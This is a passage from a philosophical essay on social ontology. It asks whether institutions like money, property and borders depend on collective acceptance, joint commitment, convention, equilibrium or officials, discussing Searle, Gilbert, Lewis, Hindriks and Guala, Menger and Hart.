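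Her neighbour thinks the army has no authority. He stays in because the soldiers shoot people, and he knows he can't do anything about it. He is at the resigned end of Searle's range, so he too accepts the curfew. But like the man who keeps off someone's land only because he fears the police, he recognises no duty to stay in.

Searle can therefore hold that a duty binds people who hate it or are apathetic about it, because they can still recognise it. He cannot say the same of people who are helpless and recognise no duty at all. If everyone in the town were like the neighbour, the curfew would bind nobody there, because Searle holds that such powers exist only while people acknowledge them. The curfew would be a threat, though the soldiers might still recognise duties to their officers.

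Searle could narrow his notion of acceptance to exclude the neighbour. It would be more realistic, though, to keep the broad notion and admit that not everyone who helps to keep an institution going also gives it authority by recognising it. His requirement of a "sufficient number" allows for this, but it does not specify how many of them must recognise a duty, and a patrol cannot tell how many residents do from finding the streets empty at nine.

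## The view that acceptance is a shared commitment

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a people's silence counted as consent if they were free to object. He and several later philosophers treat acceptance as closer to a will than Searle does. They think, in different ways, that people who accept an institution have together taken a position on it.

### Rousseau on silence

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau calls the people as a body the sovereign, and calls its will, which aims at the common good, the general will. He argues in the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable* that the people can hand over their power but not their will. They can say they now want what a certain ruler wants, but it would be absurd for them to promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow. He adds that a people that simply promised to obey would stop being a people.

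Rousseau counts silence as consent, so a ruler's commands can pass for the general will without a vote on each one, as long as the people are free to oppose them and do not. He applies the same idea to old laws in *The Death of the Body Politic*. The people could repeal a law at any time, so they keep confirming it by leaving it in place. He also thinks a law gains authority with age, because the people would have revoked it a thousand times if they had not found it good.

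Rousseau took seriously the people's freedom to object. He wanted them to hold regular assemblies, which would begin by voting on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to keep those now in charge of it. Silence between assemblies could then be taken as a sign of acceptance, because everyone would have had a chance to speak.

But even free people can be silent for reasons other than consent. An old law may survive because nobody has bothered to repeal it. People may also keep quiet because each wrongly believes that the others approve, as could happen with the Saturday market. Rousseau's inference is most convincing where people can object without much effort or risk and are regularly prompted to consider the question. It is less convincing for money, because hardly anyone ever gets to vote on whether money should exist.

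### Tuomela on accepting something for the group

Raimo Tuomela, the Finnish philosopher whose definition of a we-intention Searle attacked, tried to define the attitude that makes something a fact for a group. According to Tuomela, almost any kind of object can become money if the members of a group accept it as money. It stops being money as soon as they stop accepting it and stop mutually believing that it is money. His favourite example is squirrel fur, and Hindriks mentions that people in medieval Finland did use squirrel pelts as money.

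A trapper in such a group accepts that pelts are money, believes that the others accept it too, and believes that everyone mutually believes this. He might have this attitude only as a private person who has to get along with others, which Tuomela calls acceptance in the "I-mode". In the "we-mode", he accepts that pelts are money as a member of the group and for the group, and the members are collectively committed to treating pelts as money in their dealings with one another. *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, Tuomela's later paper, makes this commitment part of every standard case. Travellers who are all afraid of a lion, and know that they all are, share an attitude only in the I-mode, and their shared fear does not create anything.

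Tuomela and Wolfgang Balzer put the theory into a formula. Let *s* be the sentence "Squirrel pelts are money", and let CA(G, *s*) mean that the members of group G collectively accept *s*. The sentence states a social fact of the basic kind if this holds for the group:

*CA(G, s) & (CA(G, s) ↔ s)*

The first half means that the group accepts that pelts are money. The double arrow means "if and only if", so the second half means that pelts are money for the group exactly when the group accepts that they are. "For the group" means roughly that members may correctly say that pelts are money and act on it among themselves. A foreign merchant can still truly say that pelts are not money where he comes from.

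The second half also excludes facts that are not up to the group. People can collectively accept that the stars determine our fate, and treat this as true in everything they do together, but that will not make the stars determine anyone's fate.

Tuomela thought that pelts could become money only after people collectively accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that using pelts as a medium of exchange is enough to make them money. The trapper might take pelts only because he expects the baker to take them, and the baker might take them for a similar reason. This seems right about money as a mere means of exchange but is less convincing about debts. Suppose the trapper owes a merchant for salt worth twenty pelts, and the merchant refuses pelts and demands silver. The trapper will probably think the merchant has wronged him. A habit of trading in pelts does not obviously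 explain why, but a shared commitment to treat pelts as payment would.

Tuomela concedes that people may come to accept something without intending to, as long as they could have done so intentionally, and he compares his theory in this respect to social contract theories. His theory can therefore cover a group that drifted into using pelts. But the concession matters for the idea of a collective will, because the fact that people could have made a commitment intentionally is weak evidence that they ever had a purpose.

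### Gilbert on the standing to rebuke

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from what people are entitled to say to one another when something goes wrong. In Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Marta and José are walking together. If José stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he go on and to rebuke him for stopping. A stranger who happened to be walking beside him might be surprised if he stopped, but would have no standing to complain. Gilbert treats Marta's standing and José's obligation to her as the same relation.

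Gilbert explains the difference by a joint commitment, which people make together and no one of them can cancel alone. Marija Jankovic and Kirk Ludwig write in *Conventions and Status Functions* (2022) that such a commitment typically comes about when each person expresses readiness to be jointly committed and this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Marta and José need not say anything, since falling into step might be enough.

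This account requires some contact between people. Tsohatzidis (2007), in *Intentional Acts and Institutional Facts*, reports Gilbert's view that acting together needs a kind of prior agreement, and points out that people who never interact could hardly make one. The three strangers who dreamt of blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge had matching intentions but had never expressed anything to one another, so they had no joint commitment.

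Gilbert (2008), in *Social Convention Revisited*, applies the idea to conventions. On her account, a population has a convention if its members are jointly committed to accept as a body a rule that something is to be done, without presupposing any particular reason for it. Her examples include the convention that guests send a thank-you note after a dinner party, and a university department that decides to dress formally for meetings because it would be nice. Gilbert does not require a convention to solve any problem, whereas David Lewis thought that conventions solve coordination problems.

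On Gilbert's account, the standing to rebuke follows from the joint commitment. If a woman privately resolves to write thank-you notes and then forgets, she has broken only her own resolution. But if she and the others in her circle are jointly committed to the rule, the commitment is also theirs, and she owes it to them to write the note. For Gilbert, this means that they have a right against her to the action. Gilbert describes this as a special kind of ownership, as if the action already belonged to them, which is why they can demand it and rebuke her for not doing it.

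Gilbert thinks people can owe one another conformity to a silly rule, because owing someone an action is not in itself a moral matter. She also thinks a joint commitment can exist without matching personal intentions. Every member of the department might privately plan to wear jeans to the next meeting, and the department would still be committed to formal dress. A joint commitment is thus an attitude of the group as a whole, unlike Searle's collective recognition, though it may be one that no member would choose today.

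Andrei Marmor, a philosopher of law, argues in *On convention* (1996) that Gilbert's joint acceptance does not explain what reason anyone has to follow a convention, and does not distinguish conventions from many other rules. Gilbert replies to the first objection that rationality requires people to carry out their commitments, other things being equal. For example, someone who has decided to go to the dentist has a reason to go unless she changes her mind. Gilbert finds this intuitive and leaves aside why it is so. Her answer is reasonable for people who have made a commitment, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to follow the convention.

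### Whether duties require a commitment

Hindriks relies on Gilbert and Tuomela to argue that Searle's later notion of recognition is too weak to create duties. They argue that social rights and duties arise only from attitudes that involve a collective commitment, and Hindriks presumes that their arguments extend to other deontic powers.

The example of the villagers and their line of stones shows why this view is attractive. If each villager expects the others to stay behind the line, a trespasser would surprise them, but it does not follow that he owes it to them to stay out. Searle can add that the villagers believe he has such a duty, though believing that someone has a duty does not usually give him one. A commitment that the trespasser had made with them would give him that duty.

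If most people have never made a commitment to an institution, then either they have no institutional duties or they have them for some other reason. Seumas Miller offers a possible reason by basing many institutional duties on the needs that an institution serves. On his theory, a police officer's duty to arrest an attacker rests partly on the victim's moral right to protection. The officer would have that duty even if the public had made no commitment. The existence of real duties under an institution therefore does not by itself show that a shared commitment underlies it.

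### Ludwig's interlocking intentions

Ludwig thinks that ordinary individual intentions can do the work of Searle's irreducible "we intend". His argument starts from an ambiguity. "We lifted the table" can mean that each of us lifted it, perhaps on different days, or that we lifted it together. As Tsohatzidis explains, Ludwig finds the difference in the order of two phrases:

- For each of us, there was a lifting that he did.
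- There was a lifting that each of us did.

In the second case, one event has several agents. A person who wants to lift a table with her friends can intend that *we* lift it in this sense. Her attitude is an ordinary intention, and only its content involves the group.

Jankovic and Ludwig use such intentions to explain what Searle calls collective acceptance. Their example is a book club that meets in a café on Thursdays. At first some members arrive at 7:45 and others at 8:00, so some have to wait. Eventually they all settle on 8:00. Each member now intends that they all arrive at 8:00 for every meeting, and that they do so partly because the others intend it too. These intentions interlock, since none can succeed unless all the others do.

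Jankovic and Ludwig call this an effective coordinating agreement. A group has one when each member intends that the group follow a certain plan for some end whenever a certain situation comes up, and another plan would have served about as well. Despite the name, the members don't have to agree to anything aloud. They can fall into a pattern, provided they end up with the intentions a sincere agreement would have given them.

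The authors think this explains why a status function needs collective acceptance. The rules of chess determine how a pawn moves but not which objects are pawns. Two travellers who play chess with bottle tops on a train have to settle together which tops are the pawns. Similarly, people who want to trade with money have to settle what to use as money. A bottle top can serve as a pawn only if the players are willing to move it as one, so believing that it is a pawn is not enough.

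The duties that result are modest. A member who turns up late without warning lets down people who were relying on her, and she may owe them an apology. But Jankovic and Ludwig find it odd to say that the club has accepted a principle that members *ought* to arrive at eight, when arriving at eight is simply what they do.

In one way, Jankovic and Ludwig's theory comes closer to a collective will than Gilbert's, because it requires each participant to intend something. But the intention may be very narrow. They count people who conform to a convention only because of pressure from others as parties to it "under protest", since these people intend to use the relevant things in the accepted way while wishing that the group had chosen differently. For example, a republican who pays with coins bearing the king's head shares an intention with royalists to pay with those coins, but not an intention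 to have a king.

### From a book club to a country

Most users of a national currency are strangers, unlike the members of a book club, so it is hard to believe that each of them has expressed readiness to all the others, or that everyone knows that everyone has. Gilbert thinks that large populations can have joint commitments, including indirect ones, in which people first jointly commit to letting some person or body make further commitments on their behalf. A legislature with such authority could introduce a new coin without asking everyone. One would still have to explain how the whole population came to authorise the legislature.

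Jankovic and Ludwig avoid part of the difficulty by dropping the requirement of common knowledge. They describe someone who has heard of a convention that the original caller rings back when a telephone call is cut off. She suspects the convention has died out but tries it anyway. They think she takes part in it even though she is not confident that anyone else still does. A newcomer to a country could join the users of its currency in the same way, by intending to trade as they do, whoever they are. This makes it easier for strangers to share an intention, but it also means that a person may join a group she knows almost nothing about.

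Gilbert's approach seems to fit some dealings between strangers. A man who pushes to the front of a bus queue may hear complaints from people he has never met, and he is more likely to make an excuse than to question their right to complain. But he has also made them wait, so they may be complaining about unfairness rather than a broken commitment. Gilbert notes that not everyone is in a position to rebuke a wrongdoer, and that some apparent rebukes are only purported ones.

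People born into an institution raise a different problem. A girl learns to pay with coins years before she can commit herself to anything, and there may be no particular day on which she joins. Gilbert does not require participation to be deliberate, or voluntary in any strong sense, so the girl may express her readiness to share the commitment gradually, by saying "we use pounds here" and correcting her younger brother when he offers the shopkeeper a button. This plausibly explains how children come to share their elders' manners. It is less clear that it describes a commitment to money, since the girl may only be telling her brother what the shopkeeper will take.

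Suppose a farmer tells all his neighbours that he rejects money and lives by barter. He has openly expressed that he is *not* ready to be committed, so by Gilbert's standard he should not be a party to any commitment about money, and his neighbours cannot reproach him for breaking one. But the coins on his land are still money, and a court can still fine him. He lives under a status that others maintain. If a shared commitment sustains that status, the commitment belongs to the participants and should not be attributed to everyone in the country.

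### Hume's passenger

Most people neither refuse an institution nor declare themselves for it, but carry on as usual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), John Locke emphasised the idea of a tacit agreement, in which nobody has explicitly agreed but matters are otherwise as if they had. It is difficult to say in what respects matters are as if people had agreed. Language is an especially awkward case. Bertrand Russell joked that we can hardly imagine elders who had never spoken holding a parliament to agree that a cow should be called a cow. Gilbert can answer that people might express readiness by gestures before they have any words.

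In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume attacked on other grounds the idea that people tacitly consent to their government by staying in the country. He argued that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Such a man does not consent to the captain's rule by remaining on board. Hume added that a person can give implied consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and that people born under a government usually think they owe it allegiance from birth.

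Both points apply to many institutions besides government, including money. A worker whose employer pays only in the national currency can hardly avoid using it. And a shopkeeper who has never thought it was up to him whether banknotes are money has not tacitly approved of them, because he did not think there was anything to approve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Tuomela and Ludwig, who both explain institutional duties by explicit or implicit agreements. There is usually no explicit agreement, and there is no evidence for many of the supposed implicit ones.

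Rousseau could accept what Hume says about the ship. The passenger is not free to oppose the captain, so his silence does not count as consent. Jankovic and Ludwig do not need the passenger's consent to the captain's rule either. If the ship springs a leak and he takes his turn at the pumps, he and the crew share an intention to keep it afloat. Gilbert could say that the passenger may even become jointly committed to the rules on board if he openly shows that he is ready to go along with them, however reluctantly. These are good replies, but the last two succeed because they require very little of the passenger. He intends not to drown, and perhaps he owes the sailors his turn at the pumps, but it does not follow that he wants to go where the ship is going.

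A better answer to the complaint about evidence is to watch what happens when somebody breaks a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Max Weber had already described people who act as if they were in agreement, and who rely on others to do what they ought to do instead of predicting what they will do. If people were only predicting, a breach would surprise them and they would adjust their plans, whereas people with a shared commitment would ask for an explanation, and the offender would feel that he should give one. An apology from the offender is better evidence of a shared commitment than a rebuke from the others, because it suggests that he accepts their right to complain, although people also apologise out of fear.

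By this test, book clubs and perhaps thank-you notes probably involve some shared commitment. Money in everyday trade is a more doubtful case. When a café stops taking cash and accepts only cards, some customers grumble and others go elsewhere, but few are likely to think the owner has broken a commitment he made with them.

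## The view that institutions are conventions

David Hume explained property and money without appealing to consent. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes two men who row a boat together although neither has promised the other anything, because neither gets anywhere by himself. Hume thought property began in much the same way. A man leaves his neighbour's goods alone because he expects his neighbour to do the same for him, and both learn from experience that they do better this way. Hume thought languages and the use of gold and silver as money also developed like this.

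On this view, a shopkeeper takes a coin because he expects to be able to spend it, and he has not committed himself to anything.

### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into an exact definition in *Convention* (1969), drawing on game theory and especially on the economist Thomas Schelling. Lewis wanted to explain how words could have their meanings by convention without an initial agreement, which, as Russell pointed out, people without language could hardly have made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Lewis held that conventions are regularities in action that solve coordination problems. In such a problem, each person's best action depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would work.

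Driving on the right is a simple example. For Lewis, a regularity like this is a convention in a population if five things are true in almost every case where the situation comes up, and it is common knowledge that they are true:

1. Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all want to avoid collisions, for instance.
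4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, on condition that almost everyone does. If the traffic keeps right, a driver wants to keep right herself, and she also wants the next car to keep right.
5. There is some alternative that people could not follow at the same time, and almost everyone would prefer that any one more person conform to it, on condition that almost everyone did. If the traffic kept left, drivers would want the next car to keep left.

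In an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing alone. The fourth clause also requires that people not want anyone else to depart. The fifth clause requires conventions to be arbitrary. Everyone eats, but eating is not a convention, because people would not want to starve even if everyone else did.

Lewis's definition does not mention promises, we-intentions or joint commitments. He expected people to disapprove of someone who broke a convention, since she would be acting against their preferences and probably her own. But this disapproval is a result of the convention rather than part of what makes it one, whereas Gilbert's definition includes the standing to rebuke those who break it.

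### Sharing a piece of land

Lewis's third clause fits property badly, because two people who want the same field do not have the same preferences about who gets it. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, extend his approach to cases of this kind. Suppose that Ruth and Omar keep coming across pieces of unclaimed land, which Ruth would like to plant and Omar would like to graze. If both use the same piece, they fight. If neither does, they avoid a fight but waste the land. The table gives Ruth's payoff first and then Omar's:

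| | Omar uses it | Omar stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth uses it** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Ruth stays off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Ruth knew that Omar would stay off, she would do better to use the land and get 2 instead of 1. If she knew that he would use it, she would do better to stay off and get 1 instead of 0. So there is an equilibrium in which Ruth uses the land and Omar stays off, and another in which they do the reverse. They can't work out which to choose from the payoffs alone. They could each toss a coin, but then they would fight a quarter of the time and average 1 each, which is no better than never using the land.

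They can do better by paying attention to who arrived first. Suppose both follow the rule "use the land if you arrived first, and otherwise stay off". When Ruth arrives first, she expects Omar to stay off, so she gets 2 by using the land and would get only 1 by staying off. When she arrives second, she expects Omar to use it, so she gets 1 by staying off and would get 0 by using it too. The same goes for Omar, so neither can gain by breaking the rule alone.

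Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players match their actions to a signal that both can observe. A traffic light works the same way. If Ruth and Omar each come first half the time, they average 1.5. In *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, Binmore (2015) argues that the ordinary notion of equilibrium, named after John Nash, is enough for a theory of institutions. The disagreement makes little difference here, since one can also treat "use it if you came first" as a single strategy in a larger game that includes the order of arrival.

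The rule does not have to treat people equally. If Ruth gets up earlier and comes first four times out of five, she averages 1.8 and Omar only 1.2. He would be better off if the land went to whoever came second, and that rule would be a correlated equilibrium too. But he can't change the rule by ignoring it, because he would only get into fights.

Male speckled wood butterflies also play this game. When one enters a patch of sunlight that another already occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Hindriks and Guala do not want to say that butterflies have property, because the butterflies can follow only this one strategy, whereas people can represent a strategy in symbols, consider others and switch. So they define an institution as a correlated equilibrium, in a coordination problem with several equilibria, that the participants represent to themselves as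 rules, and they call this the rules-in-equilibrium account.

The view needs the equilibrium because many rules have no effect. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and it was still formally in force in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it. On many American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, people drive at up to 75, and the police leave most of them alone. Drivers have a reason not to go above 75, and the police have a reason not to stop those who stay below it, so the effective limit is 75 rather than 65.

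### How "property" becomes a name for the pattern

Ruth and Omar's practice can be put in one regulative rule:

*Whoever occupies a piece of land first has the right to use it and to keep others off.*

This rule does not contain the word "property". Hindriks and Guala introduce the word by cutting the rule in two:

- *A piece of land is the property of whoever occupies it first.*
- *If land is someone's property, she has the right to use it and to keep others off.*

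Together, the two halves have the form of Searle's "X counts as Y in context C", with the consequences of being Y spelled out. Removing the word and rejoining the halves would not change how people behave. Hindriks and Guala conclude that constitutive rules are just regulative rules with a name added. They make the same argument in a companion paper, *A Unified Social Ontology* (2014).

A name such as "property" is still useful because it reduces the number of rules people need. Suppose that people can acquire land in four ways (by occupying, buying, inheriting or receiving it as a gift) and that owning land has five consequences. They would need twenty rules to connect every way of acquiring land directly with every consequence, but the word "property" lets them use nine, four that state what makes land someone's property and five that state what follows. This partly answers an objection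 to Lewis's approach, that a mere set of conventions does not make an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the left, calling Australia "Australia" and using chopsticks, which do not together form an institution. The rules about property are connected because they all use the same term. A university or a government also has a structure of offices, which one would have to build from many such terms.

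If the derivation works, Searle was wrong to think that constitutive rules create a kind of fact that regulative rules cannot. Hindriks and Guala also point out that Searle treats table manners as regulative and chess as constitutive, which seems to commit him to denying that etiquette is an institution.

Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, suspect that the theory tacitly relies on Searle's. The physical features of a red light do not make it mean "stop". If people can coordinate by it only after they have collectively given it that meaning, then the equilibrium depends on a status function. The land example avoids this problem because Ruth and Omar, like the butterflies, can see who came first without giving anything a status. Even with the traffic light, a driver could learn just that cars come from the side when her light is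 red. But she would not learn from this that a driver who goes through a red light on an empty road at night has done something he had no right to do.

### A convention that everybody would rather change

In the land game, the rule at least makes both players better off than they would be without one. Conventions can also keep people in a situation that all of them dislike. Imagine that all the merchants in a port weigh their goods in an old unit, A, and that every one of them would prefer a newer unit, B, which makes the arithmetic easier. If a buyer and a seller use different units, the deal falls through:

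| | Seller uses A | Seller uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If everyone uses A, a merchant who switches to B on his own gets 0 instead of 1, so he does not switch. Everyone using A is therefore an equilibrium, and it also meets Lewis's definition of a convention. Everyone uses A and expects the others to, everyone prefers that one more merchant use A as long as nearly all do, and B would have worked if nearly all had used it instead. It may even be common knowledge that everyone would be happier with B.

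It takes a minimum number of merchants to escape. Suppose they meet at random and a fraction *q* of them use B. A merchant then averages 2*q* with B and 1 − *q* with A, so B pays better only if

*2q > 1 − q*, that is, *q > 1/3*.

Until more than a third have switched, each remaining merchant does better by staying with A. A guild that could get them all to switch at the same time would solve the problem, but a merchant who switches first to set an example will lose business.

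A convention need not show what people want overall, because the preference in the fourth clause of Lewis's definition is conditional. The merchant wants to use A *if the others do*, and wants the others to use A *if nearly everyone does*. He can have these preferences and still want everyone to use B. An observer who saw only the trading could not tell, because merchants who thought A the better unit would behave in the same way. Field researchers have documented real populations in which people keep following norms that most of them privately object to. If a collective will is an attitude that sets what a group aims at, the port's use of A is no evidence that its merchants have a collective will in favour of A, and if they share any aim about units, it is to stop using A.

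### Institutions as incentives

In *What is Money?*, Smit, Buekens and du Plessis go further than Hindriks and Guala and try to explain institutions by actions and incentives alone. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X", where S is a person, Z is a way of acting and X is an ordinary physical object. A traffic light is a lamp at which people have an incentive to stop when it shows red, and a simple border is a line they have an incentive not to cross.

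They imagine two castaways, Alex and Bob, who quarrel. Alex points to two rocks on opposite sides of the island and threatens to beat Bob up if he enters Alex's half. Bob makes the same threat. If both threats are credible, each man stays on his own side, and the island now has a border. Neither man has thought anything of the form "we accept". They need to understand only where the line is and how likely they are to be hurt for crossing it.

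The source of the incentive does not matter on this account. One person may stay on his side of the border because he thinks it would be immoral to cross, and another because he is afraid of being shot, but the border is the same. Smit and his co-authors give the "Cod Wars" as a real example. Iceland declared an exclusive zone of 12 nautical miles in 1958, then extended it to 50 in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. Britain did not recognise these extensions, and the two countries confronted each other at sea, but Britain eventually withdrew its fishing boats.

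The account explains well why a border can exist between people who agree on nothing. But it has trouble with the dispute between Britain and Iceland. British skippers must have known during the confrontations that they might lose their nets, so they had an incentive to stay out. Their government nevertheless denied that Iceland was entitled to the zone, and this was not a claim about incentives. The formula is also too broad. It fits the edge of a minefield, which is not a border, because people have an incentive not to cross it as a result of what others have done.

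Guzmán and Frasser, in *Rules, Incentivization and the Ontology of Human Society*, judge the two approaches about equally good at describing institutions but prefer to keep rules in the theory. Smit and his co-authors later extended their account to property, promises and companies in *Developing the incentivized action view of institutional reality* (2014).

### How money could arise without agreement

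The Austrian economist Carl Menger had already tried to explain money without supposing that anybody agreed to have it. Tieffenbach (2010) sets out Menger's account in *Searle and Menger on Money*. It begins with barter. A baker who wants shoes has to find a cobbler who wants bread, which may take her all day. She can save time by exchanging her bread for something that many people want, such as salt, even if she already has plenty of it, because the cobbler is more likely to take salt than bread.

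Menger called this quality of a good its marketability. Once some people accept salt in order to trade it on, it becomes more marketable, which gives others a reason to accept it too. Eventually one or a few goods serve as the medium of exchange for nearly everyone. The baker was only trying to get shoes, and Menger described money as the unintended result of many such efforts. He rejected the theory that it needed an "intentional common will".

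Tieffenbach reads Menger's account, which Menger did not offer as history, as an analysis of what money minimally requires, and therefore as a counterexample to Searle's 1995 claim that a status function always needs collective intentionality. The counterexample is a good one, because each trader can decide for herself to use salt as a medium of exchange, and enough such decisions make salt money. Tieffenbach doubts that the argument extends to all institutions, since it would make no sense for someone to treat a line as the boundary of his land regardless of what anyone else thought. The objection has less force against Searle's 2010 theory, which requires only individual recognition and mutual belief. But in Menger's account even these arise only at the end of the process, when people notice that everyone takes salt.

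Smit and his co-authors tell a similar story about cigarettes on an island where nobody smokes. Alex, who used to want a chicken for three shirts, announces that he will now accept twenty cigarettes for them and will keep accepting cigarettes in future. Bob and Carol now have a reason to accept cigarettes too, because they can spend them with Alex. Alex could also have started the practice by force, by demanding a cigarette from each of them every month and punishing anyone who didn't hand one over. Governments do something like this when they collect taxes in their own currency. *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, by the same authors, defines money by the transaction costs people save when they coordinate on acquiring the same thing.

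Tieffenbach shows that Menger's account leaves something out with the example of Sam, who lives where everyone trades with cowry shells. Sam runs short of shells and tries to pay with coconuts. This may be unwise, because fewer people will take coconuts, but on Menger's account nobody could rebuke him, since nobody is obliged to use shells. Searle would say that a currency involves more than this. The omission matters more for debts than for purchases, as with the trapper who offered pelts for his debt. If a seller turns down Sam's coconuts, they have no deal, but a creditor who refuses the local currency seems to be denying the debtor something he is entitled to.

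Both stories also begin with people who barter, and people can barter only if they already recognise some things as theirs to give. Smit and his co-authors acknowledge this. So Menger's account explains how money could arise among people who already have property, but not how institutions could arise among people without it.

### The Somali shilling

Somalia is a harder test than an imaginary island. Its government fell in January 1991, and the central bank collapsed with it. For many years no national government could collect taxes in shillings, pay salaries in them or make anyone accept them. People kept using shilling notes for everyday purchases, though they often used US dollars for larger ones. Businessmen and warlords ordered new notes from printers abroad, and the shilling lost most of its value. In 2017 the International Monetary Fund estimated that about 98 percent of the local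 notes in circulation were counterfeit.

Smit and his co-authors argue that the Zimbabwean dollar survived the hyperinflation of 2009 because the government paid soldiers in it, accepted it for taxes and made it illegal to refuse. These measures cannot explain why Somalis kept accepting shillings. The authors' general formula still fits, because a trader had an incentive to take a note as long as the next trader would take it from her. But that incentive comes from what people expect of one another, so the explanation hardly differs from Lewis's.

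Menger's account passes half of the test. His spiral of marketability explains why traders kept taking the notes after the bank that had issued them was gone, since everyone was used to taking them. It does not explain how the notes became money, because the state started the practice and printed paper, unlike salt, had no prior use.

The case also raises a different problem for Searle. If Somali notes counted as money because the central bank had issued them, most of the notes people carried were not money. He could reply that the rule had changed, and that any note of the familiar kind now counted. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, argues that Searle's theory can cover counterfeit money in this way, because it describes the statuses people impose without judging whether they should. That seems right, but the only sign that the rule had changed is that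 traders took the notes, and we can explain why they did without the rule.

It would be odd to call any of this the will of the Somali people. A woman who sold tea for shillings did not thereby support the men whose imported notes made her savings worth less.

### Searle's reply

Searle replied to Hindriks and Guala that equilibrium theories contribute nothing to understanding what institutions are. His main objection concerns their use of the word "right". In the land game, the players' strategies are "use if you came first" and "do not use if you came second". These are instructions, but an owner does not have to do anything with her land. The right appears only when Hindriks and Guala sum up the strategies in a single rule, and Searle accuses them of smuggling it in.

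He is right. Suppose Ruth comes first and decides to leave the field empty for a year. She has departed from her strategy and gets 1 instead of 2, but the field is still hers. Omar would wrong her if he moved in, even though, by the payoffs in the table, he would now do better to use the land. A right leaves its holder free to choose, and it remains in place even when someone would gain by violating it. The strategies have neither feature. The step from the single rule to the word "property" is sound, but it does not create the right, which was already in the rule.

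In *Understanding institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) reply that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different theories of normativity, which would specify the social and psychological mechanisms that let people override selfish desires. Guala later represented such mechanisms as costs. If Omar would gain 1 by using Ruth's empty field, but the guilt or blame would outweigh that gain, he stays off. This approach can predict what he does, and it answers Searle's complaint that game theorists must treat people as selfish. But it does not explain why using the field would violate Ruth's right, since a fine or a guard dog could change the payoffs in the same way. A full account of deontic powers therefore requires something from outside the theory, as Hindriks and Guala more or less admit.

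Searle's second argument contrasts driving on the right with keeping a promise, which binds the person who made it whether or not others keep theirs. This defeats the view that a person's only reason to keep a promise is that others keep theirs. But Lewis and his successors can still explain why the practice of promising continues. People make promises because others rely on them, and others rely on them because promises are usually kept or because breaking them has bad consequences for the person who does so. Searle suggests that the practice could survive if most people broke most of their promises, but this is doubtful, since few people would make plans based on a promise that was more likely to be broken than kept. So an equilibrium may sustain the practice without being the source of each person's obligation.

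Searle also argues that an equilibrium is not sufficient for an institution. Hume's rowers are in equilibrium, but they have not created an institution of rowing. He thinks driving on the right is not an institution either, because it does not generate rights and duties as property does. He finds the rule "the first to occupy it owns it" more suitable for bus seats than for land. Hindriks and Guala answer that simple rules of precedence lie on a continuum with sophisticated institutions such as property, marriage and money. Much of this dispute is about the word "institution", and Searle says the word does not matter. The bus seat example supports his opponents, because a passenger who finds someone in the seat she has just left her coat on is likely to feel that he has taken *her* seat. A little of what Searle calls deontic power seems to be present even there.

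Searle's argument that equilibria are not necessary is weaker. He points out that property exists all over the world although its distribution is often massively unjust, and that many people are worse off because others own so much. But an equilibrium does not have to be fair or good for everyone. It requires only that nobody can gain by departing from it *alone*, as with the merchants who are stuck with A. A landless labourer may hate the distribution of land and still lose by ploughing a rich man's field, because the rich man will have him arrested.

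The objection does count against describing institutions as solutions that benefit the people who live under them. Larue asks how anyone could say slavery benefits people in any meaningful sense. An enslaved man may have no better option than to obey, given what his owner and the patrols will do to him if he refuses, but it would be grotesque to call his obedience a solution to a coordination problem he shares with his owner.

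Searle also complains that game theorists take institutions for granted. They begin the prisoner's dilemma with a warden and two prisoners, and never ask what a prison is. This is a fair criticism of Menger's account of barter, in which the traders already own their goods, but not of the land game, in which the players only arrive, use land, stay off it or fight.

Many of these exchanges reflect a difference of purpose. In *On defining institutions*, Hodgson (2015) separates defining institutions from analysing or explaining them, and the economist Robert Sugden defends the older theory of conventions as suited to his purpose. Searle asks what a right to land is, while game theorists ask why people keep off the land. A good answer to one question can leave the other open. The game theorists' question matters at least as much for whether there is a collective will, because their answer shows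 that millions of people can keep an institution going when each is only responding to what he expects the others to do.

Searle says that under the Homestead Act there was no equilibrium among settlers, only a distribution of land that the federal government created and enforced. Hindriks and Guala could treat the enforcement as part of the game, since a settler who expects a marshal to evict him has a good reason to stay off his neighbour's farm. But the marshal's orders come from a judge, so they would also have to explain why the marshal obeys the judge, which neither they nor Searle does.

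## The view that institutions rest on officials and power

A marshal who evicts a settler from his neighbour's farm needs to know whose orders to follow. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the marshal can know this because judges and other officials share a rule about what counts as law. The settlers need not share the rule or even have heard of it. If Hart is right, a small part of the population can do most of the accepting that Searle attributes to the whole.

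### The rule that officials share

Hart argued against an older theory, associated with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that law exists wherever most people habitually obey a sovereign who backs his orders with threats and obeys nobody himself. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart objected that "obedience" is a poor description of what a judge does when she recognises a statute as law. She is using a test for identifying which rules are law, which Hart called a rule of recognition.

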